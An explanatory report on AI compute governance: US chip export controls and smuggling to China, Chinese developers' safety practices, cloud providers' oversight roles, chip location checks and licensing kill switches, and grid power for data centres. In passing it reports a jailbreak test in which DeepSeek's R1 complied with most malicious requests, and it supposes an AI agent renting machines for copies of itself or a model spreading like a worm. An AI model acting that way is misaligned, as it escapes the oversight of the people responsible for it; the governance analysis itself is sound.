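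Deliveries lagged far behind licences. Nvidia had sold none of these chips by late February, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), and in July a Commerce official said very few had shipped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the three months to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed.

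By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. At the same assumed price they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's sales. On 17 November Nvidia told investors that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not say why.

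At the start of December 2026, the H200 remains legal to license, though Nvidia isn't shipping it. American rules still bar the more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. Congressional leaders have agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has yet to pass. Eastland reports that one would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, another would require location tracking, and the third would tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the trade truce between the two countries expires in January and that their November summit did not extend it.

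### How many chips got through anyway

Chips are smuggled into China, so the export controls are a much weaker test of denying chips than the rules suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and press investigations that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates the total at 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

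Epoch AI estimates that China bought legally or made itself roughly four times as much compute as the documented smuggling cases account for, which implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal and domestic sources. Smuggled chips would then make up a fifth of China's total compute at the low end of the interval, a third at the median and more than half at the high end.

Other attempts to count the chips use online listings and customs records. CNAS (2025), another Washington research institute, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called the data patchy, and sellers may exaggerate what they have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that customs records for 2024–25 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia on the Chinese side, but $0.6 billion of exports on the Malaysian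 side. Smuggling would explain the gap, although customs errors could account for some of it.

The H100-equivalent is also an incomplete measure because it compares only chips' peak operations per second, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H20 therefore counts as about 0.15 of an H100, even though its fast memory makes it more useful than that for running models.

Chinese developers can also rent remote access to chips. Chips for data centres that Chinese companies own abroad still need licences, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), but until a rule of November 2026 these companies could usually rent access to chips owned by others. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end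 of 2026.

Nvidia was well placed to monitor where its chips went but had little commercial reason to do so closely. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the technology analyst Gregory Allen recalls a 2025 meeting at which Nvidia's export-control executives admitted they had not read press reports about smuggling methods. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December 2026 that some chips had been diverted, but maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold to smugglers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. The day before Huang testified, with Congress close to requiring chip tracking, Nvidia announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to install its tracking software.

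Even so, the controls left China with far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI alone was using. Broadcom shipped about as much compute in Google chips in one quarter of 2026.

### How far Chinese developers fell behind

Chinese models have lagged by much less than one might expect from this difference in hardware. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that, since 2023, the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of chips, because developers also differ in talent, data and money, and a follower can learn from methods the leader has already tried.

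DeepSeek shows how a developer can work around a particular restriction. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose data-exchange speed Nvidia had reduced to comply with the first rule. According to DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. These are divided into many "experts", and only 37 billion parameters are active for each token, or piece of text. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, which reduced traffic between machines, and stored many numbers in 8 bits to save memory and computation.

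The training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. V3 is weak evidence about the stricter 2023 rule because the H800 was legal to export when Nvidia designed it, although the dollar figure is often cited as proof that the controls failed. Efficiency also doesn't remove the need for chips, since a developer with ten times as many can use the same methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

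Some later progress may have come from chips that the controls were supposed to keep out. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models' published weights, which suggest the models were trained on Blackwell chips. Singh reports a similar claim about DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher. Such patterns might identify the type of chip, but they can't show whether the developer smuggled it or rented it in another country.

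Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst who considers Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's processors adequate for many tasks that use a finished model. But the *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, with a target of 2027.

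Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which raise the cost of large-scale production, and to unstable and poorly documented software for Chinese chips. High-bandwidth memory is another constraint. If Huawei can't get enough of it, extra processor chips won't help it finish more accelerators, just as extra packaging added nothing in the earlier calculation.

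Global Times points to the growth of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, from 1.02 million to 1.12 million wafers a month over one year. But this total includes every kind of chip SMIC makes, and one of the newspaper's experts names advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. He also expects the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models to last "for quite some time", which is a notable admission for a state newspaper to print.

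### Testing, safeguards and open weights

Export controls clearly reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. There is much less evidence about whether the controls changed developers' behavior in ways that affect safety, and no published study appears to isolate that effect.

Few Chinese companies have published frameworks for managing severe risks. Zhipu AI joined 15 other companies in promising one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted 12 companies worldwide with published frontier safety policies, none of them Chinese. A year earlier, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed domestic commitments that covered safety testing. The most detailed Chinese framework came in July 2025 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy, neither of which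 sells a frontier model.

Outside tests found weak safeguards in DeepSeek's R1-0528 model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The centre has an interest in the result, because it belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls. It ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers, so the test left out any filters in DeepSeek's online service. This is a fair test of the downloadable model, since anyone who runs the weights can leave out the filters too.

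Scarce chips are a poor explanation for this result. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mainly in post-training, which follows the main training run. Post-training took about 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek could have doubled that stage with about 0.2 per cent more compute in total, although it might have lacked the staff or data to make good use of it.

American developers with plenty of chips don't always do better on safety. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, graded eight developers in its safety index. The Chinese developers Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek each received a D, as did Meta and xAI. The index gives credit for public disclosure and voluntary company policies, which are less common in China, so the grades partly reflect different business norms. Still, they suggest that access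 to chips is not enough to make a developer careful.

Chinese regulation is a more likely influence on the testing that Chinese developers do. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer. The standard focuses on political content, discrimination and personal rights. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they do not protect a foreign user who downloads the weights.

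These rules took effect between the first American chip controls and the tighter version of October 2023, so a simple comparison of Chinese developers before and after the controls could not separate the effects of the two policies.

Disclosure has sometimes improved for reasons unrelated to either government. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its paper contained no dedicated safety evaluation. The version that *Nature* published in September included one, after the journal's reviewers asked for more detail. The journal could influence DeepSeek because it controlled publication, which the company's researchers wanted, and because its reviewers could read what they submitted.

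Releasing a model's weights openly makes safeguards easier to remove, and the developer can't recall the model once others have copied it. Open release, too, has several possible causes. A chip shortage might encourage it, because customers then run the model on their own hardware, but Meta released its Llama models openly while it was building one of the world's largest fleets of accelerators. Liang described open source as "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it helped attract talent. Open release also wins customers. Singh reports that small and medium-sized American businesses like Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap.

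To separate these influences, a researcher would have to compare similar Chinese developers that gained or lost access to chips at different times. The H200 licences might have provided such a comparison, since some companies received them and others did not, but so few chips were delivered before Nvidia stopped shipping that the licences made hardly any difference to supply.

### Would a longer lead make anyone more careful?

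Some supporters of the controls expect the safety benefit to appear in the United States. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that democracies could spend part of a one- or two-year lead on understanding how AI models work before building much more powerful ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would also gain commercially from the controls.

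But several American companies share the lead, so being seven months ahead of DeepSeek doesn't let Anthropic spend three more months on testing if OpenAI is only weeks behind. Supporters can answer that a government would be more willing to slow all its developers if it didn't expect China to overtake them. That is plausible, but the benefit then depends on a second policy governing how the leading companies use the time.

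Another argument for the controls is that they limit how capable a developer's models are, even if the developer doesn't become more careful. If a developer releases the weights of a model that complies with most malicious requests, the world is safer when that model is less capable. The evidence supports this argument better, since the controls have affected developers' access to compute more clearly than their behavior. But slowing developers down only postpones the danger, and by months if the past three years are a guide.

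Critics say the controls speed up China's effort to replace American technology. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a major shift by Chinese buyers towards domestic chips and attributes it to the controls, though it acknowledges that comprehensive data do not exist. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes this as the strongest argument against tighter rules, because keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market. A shift to domestic chips would also weaken any later attempt to attach safety conditions to American chips, since a developer that trains on Huawei's Ascend processors has less reason to accept them.

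But in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules, China had already set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030. It has refused to admit most of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that it would limit its dependence on Nvidia even if the US allowed the sales. The controls have probably sped up China's shift to domestic chips, but lifting them now would be unlikely to reverse it.

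Critics also worry that the controls reduce contact between the two countries' developers, and so their chances of agreeing on safety practices. Zhipu's experience gives this some support. In January 2025, eight months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, the Commerce Department accused it of helping China's military modernise and put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. If the accusation was right, there was a good reason for the listing, but the only Chinese developer to sign at Seoul still lost access to American technology, while Chinese developers that had promised nothing there could still apply for chips. Some contact has survived at other levels, and Chinese scientists have contributed to the International AI Safety Report, but those scientists do not decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model.

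## Can computing power be supplied on safety conditions?

The American chip controls depend mainly on who the buyer is. A government or supplier could instead provide AI chips only to developers that test and guard their models to an agreed standard. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI start-up Inflection, suggested in 2023 that the United States do this with its best chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite his idea as an example of the influence that control of computing power could bring.

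Safety conditions are easier to enforce on rented computing power than on chips sold outright. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control how its owner uses it, but a cloud provider supplies computing power hour by hour and can stop at any time. Conditions could be written into a cloud contract or a government licence, or built into the chip itself.

### Four roles for cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks do when they check for money laundering, and describes four roles for these providers.

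- **Securer.** The provider protects the buildings, machines and networks that hold a developer's models, so that thieves cannot copy the weights or shut the service down.
- **Record keeper.** It keeps general information about who used how much computing power, which investigators could consult after an incident.
- **Verifier.** It checks who a customer is and whether the customer's activities match what it has reported, such as the size of a training run.
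- **Enforcer.** It restricts or cuts off customers that break the rules. It might refuse to run an unlicensed model, for instance, or switch off one that was spreading like a computer worm.

The provider's own actions count as safety-relevant conduct only when it acts as a securer. Tarn, the hypothetical developer that rents 200,000 accelerators, can decide which of its employees may open the weights, but the provider's staff look after the machines that store them. Egan and Heim similarly argue that the cybersecurity promises in the voluntary commitments seven American AI companies made in 2023 would work only if compute providers kept them too.

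Enforcement makes the records and checks effective, but it is a blunt tool. The provider can stop Tarn's training run by switching off all 200,000 accelerators, but it cannot do Tarn's testing for it. The threat of a shutdown therefore has to be believable enough that Tarn does the testing to avoid it, and the provider has to be able to tell if Tarn hasn't.

### What a provider can see

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know roughly how much calculation a customer could have done. If each of Tarn's accelerators performs about 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100 during training, the 90-day run comes to

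200,000 chips × 7.776 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about six times the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 order by President Biden made developers report their training runs.

Heim and colleagues believe providers could also develop ways to tell training from other work. A large training run keeps thousands of accelerators busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, whereas the load from customers using a finished model rises and falls with demand. The table applies their assessment to Tarn, except for the last row, which goes beyond what they discuss.

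| Question about Tarn | Can its cloud provider answer? |
|---|---|
| How many accelerators did it use, and for how long? | Yes, from billing records |
| Roughly how many operations did it perform? | Yes, by converting chip-hours |
| Was it training a model or running a finished one? | Probably, from patterns of use |
| What data did it train on? | Not without access to Tarn's code and data |
| Did it run a particular safety test? | Not without access to Tarn's code and data |
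| Did it delay the release because of the result? | No, since the machines don't record Tarn's reasons |

The provider can tell much more about a model's capability than about how careful its developer is. This weakens Egan and Heim's argument that oversight of computing power would let the government verify whether leading developers were keeping their voluntary commitments. Oversight could help verify commitments that depend on the size of a training run, but a developer's cloud bill would look the same whether or not it ran the tests for dangerous abilities that it had promised.

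Business records can still be enough to enforce a ban on a particular use. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it reviewed its business records without opening the customer's data, and found evidence supporting parts of the report, including how much storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands. In September it disabled some of the services, but it acted only after journalists had told it what to look for.

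### Knowing the customer

Egan and Heim want the American government to put a know-your-customer duty on compute providers, similar to the rule that banks must establish who their clients are before opening an account. The duty would cover only customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model.

The government would set a threshold in total operations, which providers can calculate from the chip-hours they bill, and would have to revise it regularly as training methods improve. Above the threshold, providers would verify the customer's identity, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched the government's high-risk profile. The Commerce Department could then order them to refuse certain customers. A developer might avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, so providers would also have to share information. Egan and Heim want the government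 to explain how they could do so without breaking competition law.

At least one provider has supported the idea. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for know-your-customer checks in AI in 2023.

The scheme would probably reveal least about the best-known developers. OpenAI is already known to rent from Microsoft, and a regulator can question it directly. Identity checks are more useful against a shell company that hides its owner, or a new developer that suddenly begins training a very large model. Egan and Heim also mention an AI agent that tries to rent machines for copies of itself but could not prove that it is a legitimate legal entity.

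### Which duties are law

Biden's order of October 2023 began to put parts of this into practice. It directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those that trained highly capable models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order a year later, before the rule was final.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training the most powerful models, and to keep the ability to shut down the computing resources those customers were using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, puts duties on developers but has no such requirements for the companies that rent them computing power.

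The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its machines needs its cloud provider's help to comply, so it has a legal reason to demand better security from that provider. Under most proposals for conditional supply, the supplier would instead set conditions for the customer.

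Cloud providers also have to obey laws on personal data and child abuse material. For AI computing power, the broadest American duty to check customers is an export control that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule, which binds companies while the bureau collects comments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre in any foreign country if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo.

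"Large" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, the measure used in the H200 licences, added up over all the chips involved. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates, an H100 scores 15,832, which gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Tarn's 200,000 H100s would score about 3.17 billion, or 264 times the threshold. A customer with 757 H100s, just under the threshold, would need about 65 years to repeat Tarn's 90-day run.

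That puts the limit far below the frontier, but a Chinese company could still train something like the best Chinese model of 2024 on rented machines without anyone needing a licence. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months.

Renting small amounts from several linked data centres would not avoid the rule, because the bureau counts sites that share work as one. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Computing power used only for commercial recommendations, such as an online shop's product suggestions, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

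The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States because, as National Law Review points out, a chip that stays in the country has not been exported. The rule therefore doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from an American site.

### Checking the customer's customers

For anyone designing a safety condition, the most useful part of the rule is that a chip seller can no longer protect itself by not asking how its chips will be used. The seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's own customer checks, including whether companies in the restricted countries own or control any of those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale.

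The duty also continues after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it later starts to provide restricted access with chips it already has. Data centres that were providing such access before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

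Chip sellers reacted within days by telling some neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, to drop their Chinese customers if they wanted to keep buying Nvidia chips, according to a CNBC story summarised in Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*. This demand was stricter than the rule, which allows access below the threshold, and stricter than Nvidia's earlier policy of refusing customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

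This is good evidence that suppliers can pass a condition down the supply chain quickly. The neoclouds depend on scarce chips, and the sellers would rather lose some customers than risk breaking export law. But this condition is easy to check, because a data centre can find out where a customer has its headquarters much more easily than how well the customer tests its models. The example also shows that nervous suppliers may refuse more business than the law requires. If a safety condition involved expensive paperwork, such refusals could hurt small developers.

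The early effects on developers concern capability. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of Tencent's next models. Such a delay would not involve any extra care in developing them.

### Is any of the rule about safety?

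The rule's stated purpose is partly to address dangers that safety researchers also worry about. The bureau warns that rented computing power could help train models for cyber-espionage or for designing weapons of mass destruction. But the licence requirement depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, and the customer checks concern ownership. None of these provisions requires a developer to test a model, install safeguards, protect its weights or report an incident. Chinese developers therefore need a licence and American developers don't, regardless of how careful they are.

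The bureau reviews applications case by case, so officials could ask an applicant about safety. But the rule contains no safety standard, and a company has little reason to spend money on safeguards that might not affect the decision.

The bureau's authority is also uncertain. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the bureau advised companies in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The bureau now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of the centre's computing power. It has told companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's assertions about past arrangements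 "significant but contestable".

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives has passed the bill but the Senate hasn't. Anyone who tried to add safety conditions by the same route would have to defend them under an export law, and the conditions still wouldn't cover an American developer that rents machines in Texas.

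### The security conditions that the rule removed

The new rule also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in its last week. That system came closer to making chip supply depend on safety conditions, at least for security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on chips and on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Closed models are those whose weights the developer keeps private. Companies that met certain requirements could become approved data-centre operators and ship large numbers of chips abroad without a separate licence for each order.

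The requirements included physical security, checks on staff, and cybersecurity at the highest level of FedRAMP, the American government's security standard for cloud services that handle its data. Operators with the widest approval also had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and close allies, with no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

The condition would have given cloud companies that wanted to expand abroad a commercial reason to protect the model weights on their machines from theft, which matters for safety. An auditor could also check whether a company met it. But even this system did not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or hold back those that failed.

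The Diffusion Rule exempted small orders from the security requirements. A customer could buy up to 26.9 million in total processing performance (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The new limit of 12 million is less than half that, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the old limit counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new one counts the computing power that a data centre provides to restricted companies.

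The security conditions never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Companies were due to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Chipmakers and several allied governments had objected mostly to the export quotas and country tiers, so a future government might be able to revive the security standards without the rest of the rule.

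### Conditions built into the chip

A cloud provider can monitor only the chips in its own data centres. Some researchers want to build checks into chips, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the honesty of whoever has the chips.

Location checks are the closest to use. Brass and Aarne (2024) describe one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

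distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore. Signals in real networks travel more slowly, so the chip is probably much closer. The method fails if a smuggler can extract the chip's key and use it to answer from somewhere else.

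The check would help find smuggled chips, but it can't show who is using them. A chip in Malaysia returns the same result whether a Malaysian bank or a developer in Shenzhen is using it, and the result contains no information about testing or safeguards.

Nvidia's recent accelerators can already sign reports about their firmware and settings, a process called attestation, and the company has developed location software for data centres. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require exporters to report chips found in the wrong place and the government to study further mechanisms. Congressional leaders have agreed to add a location-tracking requirement to the annual defence bill.

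Usage reports would prove more about what a developer does. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that accelerators occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a detailed log of each training run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that the logged training would produce those weights.

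Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. Suppose Tarn hides a training run on 10,000 of its 200,000 accelerators, or 5 per cent. If each of those chips holds a fingerprint of the hidden model, the chance that 60 randomly chosen chips all miss it is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the inspectors would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. They would need to know about all of Tarn's chips, though, and a secret data centre would defeat the method. Shavit presents it as a plan for research and engineering, not a finished product.

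The same approach might eventually provide evidence of safety testing. Heim and colleagues expect that confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor even from the machine's owner, could one day let customers prove such details without revealing their code. A chip might sign a statement that a particular test program ran on particular weights and produced a given score. If the fingerprint of those weights matched the model Tarn later released, a regulator would know Tarn had tested the right model. The regulator still wouldn't know whether the test was good, or whether Tarn had trained the model to do well on it.

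Other designs would enforce a condition automatically. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) examines chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. A government could then refuse to renew the licence of a developer that had not completed its tests. In principle, this gives the seller of a chip the power that a cloud provider already has over a chip it rents out.

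It would also create a new danger, because anyone who stole the licensing key could interfere with data centres worldwide. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia has an interest in selling chips without restrictions, but the risk is real. Foreign buyers would worry about the American government as well as hackers, and some might buy Huawei's chips instead.

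Chips last for years, so these features would spread slowly unless a software update could add them to existing machines. An update might be able to add location checks to Nvidia's recent accelerators, but reliable usage reports probably need stronger protection against tampering than today's chips have.

### When the provider is an investor or a rival

All this assumes that cloud providers are willing to police their customers. Some of the largest providers have invested in the developers that rent from them, and some build competing models.

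Epoch AI's median estimates put the computing power of the five largest developers outside China at about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of theirs, had 2.9 million. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the rest, slightly more than half, and most of the machines they use are run by their own companies. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to these in-house fleets, so that a developer can't avoid them by calling its use internal. That seems workable for record keeping. But to enforce the conditions, Google would have to cut off its own AI division, so the threat of a cutoff would have to come from a regulator.

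OpenAI and Microsoft set up the best-known safety arrangement between a developer and its cloud provider, a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of models above a certain level of capability. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Microsoft, the cloud provider, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it and said the board had later approved the tests.

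Under new terms that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would last until 2032. They would also cover models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The rights to those later models come "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define. An independent panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence. The confirmation matters mainly because some of Microsoft's commercial rights depend on its date. The announcement does not mention Microsoft withholding computing power if OpenAI neglects its safety testing.

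Even less is public about Anthropic's contracts. In announcing their deals with Anthropic, neither Amazon nor Google said that its computing power depends on how it tests or releases models, but the full contracts are confidential and might contain such terms. The *New York Times* reported in March 2025, based on court filings, that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observer rights. Google would therefore have to rely on the cloud contract to influence Anthropic's conduct.

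In a January 2025 report on all three partnerships, Federal Trade Commission staff found that the cloud companies had obtained different mixes of revenue shares, consultation rights, some exclusive rights, and promises that the developer would spend much of the investment on their services. The staff also found that the partnerships could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about the developers. A safety condition would need these commercial tools, but the companies have mostly used them to secure business.

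Information that helps a supplier check a developer's safety can also help it compete with that developer. Suppose Google required Anthropic to hand over its test results before each training run. Google might learn about a dangerous ability early enough to object, but it would also learn what a competitor's next model could do and when it was likely to appear. Anthropic would have good reason to refuse, or to move the work to Amazon.

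A provider that sets stricter safety conditions than its competitors risks losing customers, though the risk is smaller while accelerators are scarce. Many of the largest contracts also run for years, so a provider may have to wait for a renewal or a request for more capacity before it can change the terms. If several providers agreed on the same safety conditions, a developer couldn't avoid them by switching from one of those providers to another, but competition authorities might treat the agreement as collusion unless a law allowed it.

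Given these conflicts, it may be better to give providers a smaller job. They could count chips, protect weights and disconnect a customer when a regulator orders it, while an independent evaluator examines the models and reports to the regulator. Tarn's provider would not see the test results and would only receive an instruction to continue or stop. Every provider would have to follow the same instruction, so Tarn would gain nothing by taking its 200,000 accelerators' worth of business elsewhere.

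## Does control over electricity give anyone a say in AI safety?

A cloud provider can cut off a developer's computing power, and a utility can cut off the cloud provider's electricity. Utilities and officials have the most influence over a data centre before it opens, when it still needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and usually permits.

### How long it takes to get power

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of new connections in August 2026, about nine-tenths of it for data centres. That total is over five times the grid's record peak demand, and many of the projects will never be built. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT sorted the queue in September and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its current round of studies. It provisionally put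 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier, which is for sites that need no further study. Projects in the middle tier have to wait for study results due in April 2027.

After approval, the connection still has to be built, which can require a large transformer to convert electricity from one voltage to another. The average wait for one was 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie.

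A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own power, but permanent gas plants are slow to build too. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) cites a report from Oak Ridge, an American national laboratory, that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. Temporary turbines on trailers arrive much faster. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 18 that xAI brought to its site in Southaven, Mississippi, in August 2025 alone. Their expected output totals 364 megawatts, more than xAI's first data centre was using in March 2025.

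### From megawatts to accelerators

That first data centre, Colossus in Memphis, gives a convenient conversion rate. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that in March 2025 it had 200,000 accelerators and needed about 300 megawatts:

300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 accelerators = 1.5 kilowatts each

The figure covers other equipment as well as the accelerators, and it rises with newer chips. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Removing Gas Turbines from Mississippi Data Center* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors the next expansion of Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, would add at least 220,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors and over 400 megawatts. That is about 1.8 kilowatts per processor. Applying the older rate to 400 megawatts would give 267,000 chips, about a fifth too many.

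SpaceX is also building a permanent 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for the site. At full output, it could run about 670,000 GB300s at 1.8 kilowatts each. The real number would be lower because operators keep some turbines in reserve.

### Who can refuse, and what they ask for

Control over a site's electricity is divided among several bodies. In Texas, the staff of the Public Utility Commission proposed a standard contract for large electricity users in November 2026. Its main terms, as listed by National Law Review, concern costs, reserved capacity, and data on energy and water. Local councils have power over land use, and the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September to pause new data-centre applications, according to *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* in the trade publication DCD. New York State began a year-long halt in July, according to International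 Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

| Who decides | What they can withhold | What they have asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities and grid operators | A connection to the grid | Payment for new equipment, minimum bills, forecasts of demand |
| State environmental regulators | Air and construction permits | Emission controls, pollution tests, dates for removing turbines |
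| Governors and legislatures | Approval by state agencies | Details of tax breaks, power, water, noise and ownership |
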